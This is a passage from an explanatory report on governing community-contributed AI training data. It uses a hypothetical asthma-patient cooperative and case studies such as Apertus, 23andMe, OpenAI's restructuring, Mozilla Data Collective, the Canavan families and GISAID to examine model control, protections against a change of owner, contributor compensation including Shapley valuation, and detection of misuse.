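Cautious organisations may also have waited to apply because, until May 2025, applicants were agreeing to follow a rulebook that nobody had written. The Commission then dropped the rulebook because few had applied. It is hard to tell how many were waiting, though datos.gob.es named no new organisations a year later.

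Funding is probably a larger obstacle. A recognised organisation must pay for secure storage, consent records and staff, but it cannot run the work for profit. According to the Council's text, even commercial intermediaries, which may make a profit, have struggled to find a sustainable financial model under the rules that apply to them.

EDRi's broader explanation is that most data sharing happens outside the Act's mechanisms. Hospitals share records with universities under contracts, and companies trade data directly. If that is right, a lighter version of the same regime will not attract many more organisations.

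The available evidence best supports two explanations, the low value of the label and the lack of money, but nobody seems to have asked the organisations that did not register. The Digital Omnibus would partly test the possible explanations. If the unwritten rulebook was the obstacle, more organisations should register soon after the law removes it. If money was the obstacle, new registrations should come mainly from countries where the government pays.

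## Who controls the resulting models?

Suppose the clinic's 4,000 asthma patients form a cooperative that keeps their notes on its own server. A non-profit laboratory trains a model there, takes the weights away and runs the model on rented computers. Hospitals pay to use it.

The patients still control their data, but nothing else. They can turn down the laboratory's next request, and nobody may read a note without the cooperative's permission. But the laboratory holds the weights, so it can copy the model, retrain it or license it to somebody the patients dislike. The company that owns the computers can cut off the service, and it may be able to see what hospitals ask. The laboratory's board sets the price, and it can change the laboratory's purpose or sell the model to an insurer, which would then have much of what made the notes useful without asking to see them.

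Schlag (2026), who co-leads the Swiss model Apertus, distinguishes two of these powers. Whoever runs a model sees every query, and whoever trains it decides its values and what it refuses to do. A hospital that ran the asthma model on its own machines would therefore keep its queries private, but it would still depend on the laboratory's choices unless it could afford to retrain the model.

Contributors who want a say over the model have to negotiate for it separately before training starts, because the laboratory needs them much less afterwards.

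### Three ways to release a model

The laboratory could publish the weights, keep them and let the public use the model online, or give access only to users it has approved.

| | Open weights | Hosted access | Approved users only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can profit | Anyone the licence allows, including large cloud companies | The host, and businesses that build on the service | The operator, and approved users if their contracts allow it |
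| Who can misuse it | Anyone with a copy | The host, and users who get past its filters | The operator, approved users, and anyone to whom they leak it |
| Who can stop misuse | Courts and regulators, if they can find the user; nobody can recall the copies | The host, which can block users or switch the model off | The operator, which can refuse or end access |

Open weights help careful and careless users alike. In *Switzerland’s open AI model could help guard the web*, Ibrahim (2026) writes that open models can help people defend their systems against cyberattacks, but criminals can exploit the same abilities.

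Hosted access solves part of this problem by giving one organisation a lot of power. The host can block a fraudster, but it can also triple the price or quietly change how the model answers. If the host itself misuses the model, users can't do much except leave.

Approved access works best when users never receive the weights. If a hospital uses the asthma model on the laboratory's computers, the laboratory can end its access in minutes. If the hospital gets its own copy, the laboratory has only a contract to enforce, and a single leak would turn the model into an open-weight model that nobody had agreed to. Somebody also has to decide whom to approve, and a small patients' charity may find the application harder than a drug company does.

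### Does openness prevent capture?

Supporters of open weights argue that openness is the best defence against a takeover. An insurer that bought the laboratory could close a hosted model, but it could not take back copies that hospitals already had. People who disliked the new owner could also fork the last open version (continue developing it separately) without the board's permission.

One objection to open release is that large companies can exploit open resources more easily than anyone else. Tarkowski and Warso (2024), in *Commons-based data set governance for AI*, use the term "paradox of open" for the way sharing can challenge a concentration of power but can also strengthen it. A cloud company can download the asthma model and offer it more cheaply than the laboratory, because it already owns the computers. Under a permissive licence, it can keep its improvements secret. It then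 learns from its customers' questions how to build a better version.

In *A data pathway to building public AI*, Tarkowski argues for pairing shared data with public model-building. Unless developers of public and open-source models are the main users of the data, it will mostly benefit companies already able to exploit it. The alternative, heavily restricting access, would also give the public little value.

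Openness seems to protect an existing model much better than the next one. A fork needs engineers, computers and money, and without them it soon goes out of date. The absorption argument is weaker when contributors care mainly about keeping a tool available. If a tenants' service can still run the model for free, it can continue even if a company profits from the same weights.

### Apertus, a public model in use

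Apertus tests some of this in practice. Two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built the model with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. According to EPFL AI Center's *Apertus*, CSCS contributed over 10 million hours of processor time, and the ETH Board, which oversees the two universities, also provided funding. The telecoms company Swisscom is a strategic partner.

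Researchers decide the project's direction. Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut of EPFL lead it with Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich. The Swiss National AI Institute, which the two universities jointly founded, runs the wider Swiss AI Initiative. The ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland* says researchers from the two universities fill the institute's supervisory and management bodies in equal numbers. It mentions CHF 20 million in funding from the Board for 2025 to 2028. It does not mention seats for the public or for people whose text trained the model.

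Tarkowski expects public AI to have public attributes (such as openness), a public function, and public control. Apertus clearly has the first two. Public control is less direct, because Swiss voters can influence the project only through the government that funds the universities.

#### How its makers treated opt-outs

Websites can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated crawlers to stay away. Most developers who respect these files check them only when they collect a page, so if a site starts blocking crawlers later, its old pages stay in use. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) applied objections retroactively. They checked the January 2025 robots.txt files of the million websites that supplied the most text in English and the million that supplied the most in other languages. If a site blocked AI crawlers by then, they removed its text from the whole collection,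 back to 2013.

This removed about 8% of the researchers' English tokens and 4% of their multilingual ones, a modest loss for respecting the choices of site owners who had changed their minds over the years. But it is still an opt-out, and the researchers treated a site with no available file as usable. It also leaves the choice to the site's owner. If Inês had posted about her asthma on a forum, only the forum's owner could have objected, and if it was a small forum outside the top million sites, the objection might have had no effect.

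Hernández-Cano and colleagues also replaced email addresses, internet addresses and bank account numbers with markers. They left about 2% of the tokens out of the calculation that adjusts the weights, so that the model would not learn complete passages. This suppressed word-for-word recall even of test passages the model had seen 128 times. The model could still learn a fact about someone and state it in different words.

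People can ask the team to remove personal data. On *Apertus-70B-2509*, the page for the larger original model, the Swiss AI Initiative advises users to download, every six months, a filter that reflects deletion requests. According to the same page, no filter was available yet in July 2026. Even when one exists, each person running the model will have to choose to install it.

#### How it stands in 2026

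The universities and CSCS released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026. It can process images and audio, and CSCS (2026) reports better reasoning and instruction-following. Its Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use. Swiss academics can use the model through CSCS's own service, while Public AI offers hosted access to everyone else.

Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports that Apertus has been downloaded over four million times. Downloads are a poor measure of use, but Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the project's community work, knows of at least 70 outside deployments and more than a hundred modified versions. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate administrative documents, including personal papers at its migration office. AI Singapore adapted the model for South-East Asian languages without the Swiss team's involvement, which is what supporters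 of openness hope for.

Apertus's weak point is its performance. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses the model, estimates that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch. Liip, a Zurich digital agency, found version 1.5 much more useful but has not yet used it for clients, partly because its answers stray from their sources more than commercial models' answers do. The Apertus team plans to release version 2.0 in 2027.

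A company with a better model has little reason to take over a weaker one, so this record does not settle the argument about absorption. Companies may be more interested in the published code and data-preparation scripts. The record does show how much a public model depends on its funders. Anyone can keep version 1.5, but version 2.0 needs a large share of Switzerland's public computing power, and Lavrovsky acknowledges that people disagree about how to allocate it.

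Apertus has also begun to receive donations. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that Apertus's researchers will get feedback volunteered by users of the company Proton's AI assistant. Those users are helping to improve a model that anyone can inspect, but they get no vote on what the team does with it.

### Six principles for a data commons

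Open Future, a European think tank, approaches the problem from the dataset. Tarkowski and Warso's paper for it treats training data as a commons, meaning something a community manages together under agreed rules. They propose six principles:

1. Share as much as possible while keeping the necessary restrictions. Sensitive material can stay behind controlled access.
2. Be transparent about the data, by documenting where it came from and how somebody prepared it.
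3. Respect the choices of the people in the data and of those who created it.
4. Protect the commons. Companies that profit from it should give something back, and the people who maintain it need fair conditions.
5. Ensure quality, including by looking for bias and illegal material.
6. Establish trusted institutions and involve the community in decisions.

The asthma cooperative could follow all six by keeping the notes on its server, publishing a description of them, honouring withdrawals, charging companies, checking for missing groups of patients and letting members vote. Its dataset would be well run, but it would have no control over the laboratory's model unless its contract granted some. Tarkowski and Warso recognise part of this gap and call for new mechanisms where share-alike is not enough.

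In a later submission to the European Commission, Open Future goes further and calls for European AI models that are themselves democratically governed. It also wants citizens to help govern datasets. Open Future does not explain in the submission who could overrule a board that ignored citizens.

### 23andMe changes hands

The genetic testing company 23andMe shows what can happen to data when its holder runs out of money. Customers sent in saliva to learn about their ancestry and health risks, and the company stored the data and the samples. About 80% of its more than 15 million customers had agreed to research use, according to company figures in Michigan Public (2025).

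23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. Regeneron, a drug company, won an auction with a bid of $256 million and promised to honour the existing privacy policies. More than two dozen states sued to stop the deal. They argued that genetic information was unlike the property usually sold in a bankruptcy, such as office furniture. The bidding then reopened, and a non-profit, TTAM Research Institute, won with $305 million (OPB, *Judge OKs sale of 23andMe to a nonprofit led by its founder*, 2025). Anne Wojcicki, 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive, had set up TTAM in May to buy the company's assets.

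Many regulators accepted 23andMe's new buyer. Pennsylvania's attorney general, for example, formally objected to the sale in June but supported it by the end of the month. But Kentucky demanded "express consent" from every customer in the state before any genetic data was transferred, and Utah joined it, as Privacy Daily's *Nearly 20 States Bless 23andMe Sale After New Buyer Announced* (2025) reports.

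Judge Brian Walsh approved the sale on 27 June. California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah still opposed it, according to Global News. California's attorney general argued that the sale broke the state's genetic privacy law and asked the courts to pause it. A federal appeals court refused, and a temporary stay expired on 12 July, according to *23andMe Wins Eighth Circuit Decision Allowing Sale to Move Forward* by Paul, Weiss, the company's lawyers.

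The states won concessions. The Utah Attorney General tells customers that the same privacy policies still apply, that they can permanently delete their data at any time, and that state regulators have a way to check. But the sale did not require customers to agree to the new owner, so anyone who missed the news stayed in by default. By the sale hearing, the company had about 13 million customers, down from 15 million, and some of that drop may be people who deleted their accounts.

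The Utah notice also reassures customers that there will be "no transfer of customer DNA", because the data stays where it is. This is accurate about where the data is stored, but it doesn't address Kentucky's concern that a different organisation would now make the decisions.

The result was probably better for research donors than a sale to Regeneron, but much of that was luck. TTAM offered $49 million more than Regeneron's first winning bid. A charity without a rich founder would have had little chance, even with an excellent privacy policy. TTAM's leader was also chief executive during the 2023 security breach that affected 7 million people, so the change to non-profit status is not in itself evidence of better care.

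### OpenAI changes its structure

OpenAI's need for money put its purpose under pressure, even though it did not go bankrupt or sell itself. It began in December 2015 as a non-profit that promised to develop AI for humanity's benefit, without needing to make a financial return. In 2019 it created a company that could take investment. The non-profit's board controlled the company, and the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Any returns above that cap would go to the non-profit.

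In November 2023 the board used its power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, the largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. The non-profit formally had complete control, but it could not run the company without the staff and Microsoft's computers.

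In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning the company into a public benefit corporation, a business that must consider a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The non-profit would hold shares but lose control. OpenAI argued that it needed far more capital than it had expected, that investors wanted ordinary shares, and that the change would make the non-profit one of the best funded in history.

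*Not For Private Gain*, an April 2025 open letter whose signatories included law professors and former OpenAI employees, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. It argued that the non-profit's authority over the technology was the safeguard OpenAI had promised the public, and that no amount of money could compensate for giving it up.

OpenAI changed its plan in May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, and completed the revised version on 28 October. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26% in the company, worth around $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The attorneys general obtained a commitment that directors would put the mission first on questions of safety and security. A safety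 committee at the foundation can halt a release.

OpenAI presents this as continued non-profit control with much greater resources. Critics such as the consumer group Public Citizen doubt that the foundation will restrain the company, particularly because nearly the same people sat on both boards when the deal closed. They also object to the removal of the profit cap. Profits above the cap once belonged to the non-profit, but now go to all shareholders in proportion to their stakes.

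The critics have the stronger case on the money, because a fixed share is different from a right to everything above a limit. The outcome on control is better than the December 2024 proposal because two public officials had the power to object. People whose writing trained the models never had comparable power.

### Protections against a change of owner or purpose

The asthma cooperative could ask the laboratory for several protections before it hands over anything.

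An asset lock requires a charity's property to stay with its charitable purpose, even if the charity closes. In the United States, the state attorney general normally enforces the lock, and donors usually cannot. In Britain, charity regulators enforce it, while a separate regulator oversees community interest companies, a type of business with a lock built in. But a lock mainly protects the property's value, so the laboratory could often comply with it by selling the model to an insurer at a fair price and spending the money on asthma research. The patients would still lose the model. The cooperative should therefore ask for a lock that names the model and forbids its sale outside the charitable sector.

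Seats on the board would give patients information and a voice, but a single patient among nine directors can lose every vote and normally owes loyalty to the laboratory rather than to the patients. A veto over a few decisions, such as selling the model, publishing the weights or changing the laboratory's purpose, would be stronger. If the laboratory's constitution gave this veto to the cooperative, the cooperative could ask a court to block a decision taken without its consent. A veto can stop a sale, but OpenAI's experience in 2023 suggests that it cannot make engineers stay or a cloud company keep the computers running.

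The cooperative could also limit transfers by contract. The laboratory's permission to use the model would end if it sold the model, changed its purpose or came under new ownership. The cooperative could sue over a breach, and a careful buyer would find the clause before paying. Insolvency weakens this protection, because bankruptcy law often overrides terms that cancel a contract merely because one side is insolvent. A clause that depends on who takes over, or on what they plan to do, has a better chance of being enforced. 23andMe's customers had no such clause, and the company's privacy statement had warned them that a bankruptcy could lead to the sale of their data.

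Laws can also limit transfers, as the genetic privacy laws of Kentucky and Utah were meant to do. Attorneys general can enforce these laws, so customers don't each have to hire a lawyer. The attorneys general failed to stop the 23andMe sale, but the better offer and the extra conditions came after their objections, so a legal challenge may be worth making even if it fails.

The last protection applies if the laboratory runs out of money. Its contract could require it to delete the notes and the model, or to release the weights to the public. Deletion protects privacy but destroys something that creditors may want to sell, so the person managing the insolvency has a reason to resist. The cooperative could go to court, and a data protection authority could order the erasure of personal data, but neither could easily prove that no copy survived. Release is easier to carry out, because an independent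 agent can hold a copy of the weights from the start and publish it when the agreed event occurs. Release would suit a translation model trained on public text, but it could expose private information if the model had memorised medical notes.

For the asthma model, the cooperative could instead name a successor in advance, such as a university hospital, and deposit a copy of the weights with the agent, to be released only to that hospital. The hospital would need to agree to the same terms and have money to run the model. The cooperative kept the notes on its own server, so a buyer of the laboratory's assets would not get them.

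## What should contributors receive in return?

Suppose the asthma model works and hospitals pay the laboratory $10 million a year to use it. The patients whose notes trained it might want free use of the model, credit, money, or something that helps people with asthma generally. Frazier suggested some of these but did not explain how to calculate them.

| Return | Where it works well | Main difficulty |
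|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Contributors need the tool themselves | Everyone else may have free access too |
| Credit | Artists, researchers and organisations | Naming a patient reveals the illness |
| Fixed payment | Work that takes time, such as recording speech | The parties must agree a price before they know what the data is worth |
| Share of revenue | Small groups with valuable data | Large groups get tiny sums, and a free model may earn nothing |
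| Benefit to a community | Large groups with a shared need | Some contributors may get nothing |

Crediting contributors costs almost nothing, and the credit can go to a group, which is what most of the choristers recorded for Serpentine wanted. The laboratory could credit the clinic without naming any patients.

A community benefit could be a neighbourhood asthma nurse, or cheaper use of the model by public hospitals. Contributors cannot assume that their data will lead to such benefits. Hanley, Yeh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* that recordings of epileptic seizures used to lead mainly to tools for detecting seizures, because developers needed data labelled for each task. A general-purpose model trained on the same recordings could be used to monitor office workers' attention. Contributors therefore have a greater need for a written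 promise about who will benefit as models become more general.

### Access to a model that everyone can use

If the laboratory lets everyone use its model, Inês gets nothing more than a neighbour who refused to donate. If only contributors can use it, the model is much less public, because it would exclude people with no medical records and people whose illness is too sensitive to share. If the laboratory publishes the weights, it can't reserve access for contributors.

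One compromise is to give everyone free basic use and contributors something extra. Suppose the tenants' service has 5,000 users and can pay for 100,000 answers a month. An equal split would give each user 20 answers. The service could instead give everyone 15 and divide the remaining 25,000 among its 500 contributors, who would each get 50 extra.

This is a real reward, but it takes five answers a month from each of the other users. It also shrinks as more people contribute. With 2,500 contributors, each would get only ten extra answers, and if all 5,000 users contributed, everyone would be back at 20. The service could keep the reward at 50 only by finding more money or cutting basic use further.

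Extra capacity may also go to people who don't need it. Once Inês's landlord has fixed the damp, another 50 answers are little use to her, while a tenant facing eviction may run out. Early access to features would disadvantage other users less, since they would get the same features a month later. In the EU, any extra benefit must be modest enough that people remain free to refuse consent.

Access is a better reward when the model isn't public. In *Who Gets to Own the Data That Builds AI?* (Cullen, 2026), E.M. Lewis-Jong, founder of the dataset-sharing platform Mozilla Data Collective, says some communities want to give developers their data in exchange for free use of the model. Under such a deal, a village whose recordings improve a company's translation tool would get free use of a tool that others have to pay for.

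A public project could also offer access to a group instead of to individual donors. For example, the asthma cooperative could require free use for every public clinic in Portugal, while private hospitals pay. Inês's neighbour would still benefit without donating, but that matters less if the patients wanted to improve asthma care.

### How much is one contribution worth?

If the cooperative prefers money, it might want to pay more to those whose data helped more. The simplest measure is the leave-one-out value, which is how much worse the model performs when trained without one contributor's data than when trained on everyone's.

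Suppose three clinics contribute notes. Clinics A and B treat similar adults, while C treats children. The table shows how many points of accuracy each combination adds to a basic model.

| Data used | Points added |
|---|---|
| A alone | 10 |
| B alone | 10 |
| C alone | 0 |
| A and B | 12 |
| A and C | 16 |
| B and C | 16 |
| A, B and C | 18 |

Without A, the gain falls from 18 points to 16, so A's leave-one-out value is 2. B's is also 2. Without C, the gain falls to 12, so C's value is 6. By this measure, C deserves three times as much as A, even though its notes are useless on their own.

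A clinic's Shapley value is the average number of points it adds on joining, taken across every order in which the clinics could have joined. The measure comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley's work on cooperative games.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| C, A, B | 16 | 2 | 0 |
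| C, B, A | 2 | 16 | 0 |
| Average | 7 | 7 | 4 |

The ranking is now reversed. In general, for a set N of n contributors, where v(S) is the performance of a model trained on the data of group S, contributor i's Shapley value is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

summed over every group S that does not include i.

The two measures disagree because A and B are partly interchangeable. If either leaves, the other makes up most of the loss, so leave-one-out gives each little credit. But if both left, the whole gain would disappear. Leave-one-out values add up to only 10 of the 18 points, whereas Shapley values always add up to the total. If the clinics divided $18,000 in proportion to each measure, A would get $3,600 under leave-one-out and $7,000 under Shapley.

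Shapley values seem fairer for dividing a reward, since clinic A should not lose out merely because clinic B has similar patients. Leave-one-out is more useful if the laboratory wants to know which single clinic's withdrawal would hurt it most.

Neither method is practical for individual patients. Exact Shapley values require the model's performance for every possible group of contributors. Three clinics form eight groups, including the empty one, but twenty would form over a million. Leave-one-out needs only one extra training run per contributor, but that is still 4,000 runs for the clinic's patients. Training is also partly random, so two runs on identical data could differ by more than the effect of Inês's notes.

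Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, propose estimating the value of datasets by training small models on samples and using the results to predict how much the datasets would improve a larger model. Developers would pay for a bundle of datasets according to the predicted improvement, and contributors would split the money using something like Shapley values. Nobody has built this system, and they leave open whether the estimates would hold for different kinds of data and models.

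The value of a contribution also depends on the test, so whoever chooses the test partly decides who gets paid. If the laboratory measures average accuracy, notes from a patient with a rare form of asthma may be worth nothing, because they hardly change the average. If it tests rare cases, the same notes might be the most valuable in the collection.

Contributors can also game the calculation. If clinic A submitted its notes twice under different names, its combined Shapley value would rise from 7 to about 8.3, although the model would be no better. The laboratory would need to check for copies. It would also have to keep track of who supplied which notes for as long as payments continued, which conflicts with removing identities early.

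### Ten cents each

Even a perfect measure might not be worth using. If the laboratory shared 1% of its $10 million revenue among a million contributors, each would get

(0.01 × $10,000,000) ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.10.

Calculating and sending each payment would probably cost more than ten cents. If the laboratory gave away its entire revenue, leaving nothing to run the model, contributors would get $10 each.

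The same $100,000 would give 4,000 patients $25 each, or eight people who recorded speech in a rare language $12,500 each. Individual payments therefore make sense mainly for small groups. For a million people, a common fund could do more, similar to how the Esethu scheme spends its licence fees on new recordings.

Contributors can receive ownership instead of cash. *Incentivizing the sharing of healthcare data in the AI Era* (Panagopoulos, Minssen and colleagues, 2022) describes LunaDNA, a health research platform that offered people shares in the organisation in return for their data. But ownership split among a million people, like a cash dividend, gives each person very little.

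Panagopoulos and colleagues propose copying the societies that collect royalties for musicians. Companies would use health data freely, and an organisation acting for patients would then claim part of the value the data helped create. The researchers argue that patients who withhold data to raise its price may instead lower the price, because companies with less data develop fewer applications and so need less data. If a company refused to pay, patients could deny it the explicit consent that EU law normally requires for health data.

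The comparison with music is only partly convincing. A radio station can list the songs it has played, whereas the asthma model's answers don't show whose notes helped. The threat to refuse consent would also be stronger before training than afterwards. Equal payments would avoid having to value each person's notes, but the organisation would still have to find out which companies had used the notes.

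### Seventy-three data deals

Companies already pay large sums for training data, but mostly to other companies. Jia and colleagues compiled 73 publicly disclosed deals from 2016 to 2025, recording the buyer, the supplier, the type of data and any published price. They also gave each deal one or more codes for confirmation by public sources, unclear status, litigation, recurring payments, and a share for the people who created the data.

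Jia and colleagues found no published sum for 57 of the 73 deals. Of the 16 with a published sum, 15 did not share revenue with creators, and together those 15 were worth at least $677.3 million. Six of the 73 deals shared revenue, but a figure was published for only one, a licence involving the publisher HarperCollins at $2,500 per book. Jia and colleagues conclude that creators' documented royalties round to zero.

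This is better evidence of secrecy than of what creators earn, because the other five revenue-sharing deals may have paid them a lot or almost nothing. The total is also rough, because it counts five years of News Corp's $250 million agreement with OpenAI but only one year of Google's $60 million-a-year agreement with Reddit. The Reddit deal is not coded as recurring either, so the count of three recurring deals looks too low. One of the four entries coded as litigation is the New York Times' dispute with OpenAI, which is a lawsuit over unlicensed use rather than a deal.

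News accounts for 26 of the entries, and journalists usually earn a salary, so they may have been paid for their work even without a royalty. The criticism is stronger for Reddit, which had data licences worth $203 million by early 2024 and passed none of the money to the volunteers who wrote the posts. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their list leans towards large, American and English-language deals.

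An organisation that collects other people's data, including through a donation scheme, can sell it without sharing the money unless its agreement with those people says otherwise.

### Mozilla Data Collective

Mozilla Data Collective lets the organisation that uploads a dataset choose the terms. It can share the data openly, require credit, allow only educational or research use, limit use to certain regions, or charge. SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI’s data economy around trust* (2026) traces the idea to Common Voice, whose volunteers began to ask who benefited when AI companies used their open recordings. Some still preferred open licences, while others wanted more control or compensation.

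The Mozilla Foundation (2026) reports that the platform had just over 300 datasets when its first version launched in September 2025 and over 600 by May 2026. More than 190 organisations had shared these datasets, which covered more than 300 languages and included Romansh newspapers and oral histories in Mada, a language of Cameroon. The foundation also announced that uploaders could review each request before a download. It has spun the platform off as a British social enterprise and committed up to $10 million to it.

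Paid datasets followed on 30 July 2026. Pangeanic (2026), a language data company that joined as an early provider, says that verified organisations can list datasets for sale. The uploader receives the whole licence fee, and the buyer pays the platform another 5%. If a community charges $1,000, the buyer pays $1,050.

Communities keep much more of the price than they would with most intermediaries, but the platform needs a lot of sales to survive on a 5% share. To earn back $10 million, it would have to sell licences worth $200 million, almost 30% of the total value of the disclosed deals that Jia and colleagues found. The published figures count datasets rather than sales, so they don't show how much communities have earned.

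If a company uploads recordings of 500 people, the company receives the whole fee and may not share it with every speaker. Providers have to promise that they treated participants fairly, and Lewis-Jong told Cullen that the platform has turned down money when accepting it would have broken its rules on paying data workers. The people in a dataset would still be safer if they had their own agreement with the uploader.

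Enforcement is another weakness. Mozilla Data Collective's (2025) provider terms from November 2025, which predate paid datasets on the platform, made uploaders responsible for enforcing their licences. The platform could act against a user who broke a licence, but it didn't have to. Unlike a large publisher, a village archive probably can't afford to sue. The same terms banned personal data and health information without special written approval, so the platform suits newspapers and folktales much better than Inês's asthma notes.

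### The Canavan families

Contributors who don't ask for money can still feel cheated. Canavan disease is a fatal genetic disorder that is most common in Ashkenazi Jewish families. In 1987, Daniel Greenberg, the father of affected children, asked the researcher Reuben Matalon to look for the gene. Families donated blood, urine and autopsy tissue. They also raised money and built a confidential register of affected families around the world.

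Matalon's team isolated the gene in 1993, which made it possible to test parents and fetuses. The patent application followed in 1994, without the families' knowledge. Miami Children's Hospital, where Matalon then worked, began to restrict testing and charge royalties after the patent was granted in 1997. The Jewish Journal reported that the Canavan Foundation had to stop offering free screening when it learned it would owe royalties.

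The families and three non-profits sued, saying they had expected affordable tests and research that stayed in the public domain. In *Greenberg vs. Miami Children's Hospital Research Institute, Inc*, a federal judge in Florida dismissed all but one of their claims (Moreno, 2003). He held that people who voluntarily give tissue to research no longer own it, and that a continuing right to the results "would cripple medical research". He also found that researchers who accept donations do not automatically owe the donors a duty of loyalty.

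The surviving claim, unjust enrichment, required the families to show that they had given the hospital a benefit, that the hospital had knowingly kept it, and that keeping it without payment would be unfair. Moreno let the claim continue because the families had described investing time and money in a long collaboration, which was more than a simple donation.

Greenfield (2006) treats the ruling in *Greenberg v. Miami Children's Hospital* as a precedent for challenging the commercial use of human genetic material. The precedent is limited because Judge Moreno decided only that the unjust enrichment claim could proceed. The parties settled later in 2003, so the court never decided that claim. The settlement allowed free use of the gene in some research, but the hospital kept collecting royalties on clinical tests.

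Someone who donates chat logs by ticking a box would have a weaker case than the Canavan families, because ticking a box looks much more like a simple donation. A patients' cooperative that also raised money and checked the model's answers would be closer to a collaborator. Both would do better to put their expectations in writing. The families had an understanding about affordable tests, but Moreno noted that they had never explicitly limited the use of their register. A clause capping the price of a test or giving patient charities a free licence might have prevented the dispute.

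### GISAID

GISAID, a database of virus sequences, offers contributors credit and some control instead of money. It grew out of a dispute over bird flu. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending virus samples to the World Health Organization, objecting that companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Some scientists also hesitated to put their sequences in fully open databases, where a better-funded laboratory could publish an analysis of them first.

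The database opened in 2008 with a compromise. Anyone can use the sequences free of charge after identifying themselves and accepting the terms, without having to contribute anything. Users must credit the laboratories that supplied the data, try to collaborate with them, and not pass the data to people who have not accepted the terms. GISAID avoids the access problem because it rewards contributors through these obligations on users.

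By 2023 it held more than 15 million sequences of the virus that causes COVID-19. The urgency of the pandemic explains some of that, but laboratories that might have avoided an unrestricted database were willing to use this one. However, the terms also limit what others can do with the data. In 2021, hundreds of scientists signed an open letter calling for COVID-19 sequences to go into fully open databases, where people could share and combine them more easily.

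Critics also object to how GISAID is run. In March 2023, it suspended several researchers who had analysed sequences from the market in Wuhan linked to early COVID-19 cases. GISAID said they had broken the rules on working with the Chinese scientists who supplied the data. The researchers replied that they had offered to collaborate, and they later regained access. The following month, the journal Science reported that other scientists had lost access without a clear explanation, and that outsiders found it hard to tell who made GISAID's decisions.

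Honest people can disagree about what a duty to "try to collaborate" requires, so the organisation that interprets it has a lot of power. If the asthma cooperative copied GISAID's terms, it should define more precisely what users owe contributors and let someone independent hear appeals.

### Does payment spoil a gift?

Some people object to paying donors at all. In *The Gift Relationship* (1970), the social researcher Richard Titmuss argued that paying for blood discourages people who want to help others and attracts people with a reason to hide an illness. Someone who would give an asthma charity their notes for free might feel insulted by an offer of ten cents. Payment could also attract people who invent conversations with a chatbot to earn more.

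The evidence from blood donation is mixed. In *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, Mellström and Johannesson (2008) offered Swedish students about $7 to become donors. The share of women who agreed fell from 52% to 30%, but men were not significantly affected. Letting people give the money to charity removed the effect. But in a 2013 review in *Science*, Lacetera, Macis and Slonim found that almost all the rewards tested in real blood drives increased donations. Many of these rewards were gifts or vouchers rather than cash. Payment seems to put some people off in some cases, but not reliably. Data donation may differ because it takes less effort than giving blood and carries longer-lasting risks.

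The opposite objection is that unpaid donation exploits people. If a company earns millions from a model, calling the data a gift can be a way to avoid paying for it. Reddit's volunteers are an example. An unpaid scheme may also exclude people who cannot afford to spend an afternoon recording sentences, making the data less representative.

But payment does not guarantee fairness. Lewis-Jong gives the example of a student who sells a permanent, unlimited clone of their voice for a few hundred pounds, without knowing that professional actors charge thousands. Someone who needs money for rent may also accept risks that a richer person would refuse, which is a particular worry with medical records.

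The exploitation argument is stronger when someone else profits from the result or restricts it. If Inês gives her notes to a laboratory that makes no profit and offers its model free to every clinic, it is hard to say who is exploiting her. The Canavan families were happy to donate tissue, time and money, but they objected when the hospital charged for a test they had expected to be affordable.

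Payment for work is also different from payment for data. A speaker who spends ten hours reading sentences aloud has done work, and a project with a budget should pay for it. Inês's asthma notes already exist, and paying for them would mainly reward her for accepting a risk to her privacy. The asthma cooperative could therefore pay patients who spend time checking the model's answers, and treat the notes as a gift.

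The cooperative could make that gift conditional. The patients would get no money as long as the laboratory only covered its costs. If hospital fees produced a surplus, or a company took over the model, a fixed share would go to a patient-controlled fund for asthma care.

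## How can misuse be detected and put right?

Consent forms, contracts and vetoes protect Inês only if somebody notices when an organisation ignores them. Suppose the clinic has passed her asthma notes to the laboratory. Something could go wrong at any stage, and the evidence would be in a different place each time.

| Stage | Possible breach | Evidence | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | The clinic shares the notes of a patient who refused | A shared note with no matching consent | The clinic, or an auditor |
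| Storage | A receptionist reads a neighbour's notes | An entry in the access log with no appointment to explain it | The clinic |
| Approved use | A researcher copies the notes and offers them for sale | A record of the download, and later an advertisement | Whoever runs the server, and anyone who finds the advertisement |
| Training | The laboratory uses the notes for a model the patients rejected | Training records, and perhaps traces in the model | The laboratory; outsiders can only test the model |
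| Release | The model repeats a patient's details | The answer itself | Users, who may not recognise the patient |

Inês would see almost none of this herself. The clinic and the laboratory hold most of the evidence and have little reason to publicise it.

### Records, logs and secure environments

A provenance record lists where each note came from, what its donor agreed to, who changed it and which models trained on it. The laboratory can make this record harder to falsify with a hash, a short code calculated from a file. Changing one letter of the file changes the code. If the laboratory gives the patients' cooperative the hash of its training list before training starts, an auditor can later check that nobody has edited the list. But the hash cannot show whether the laboratory also trained on something it left off the list.

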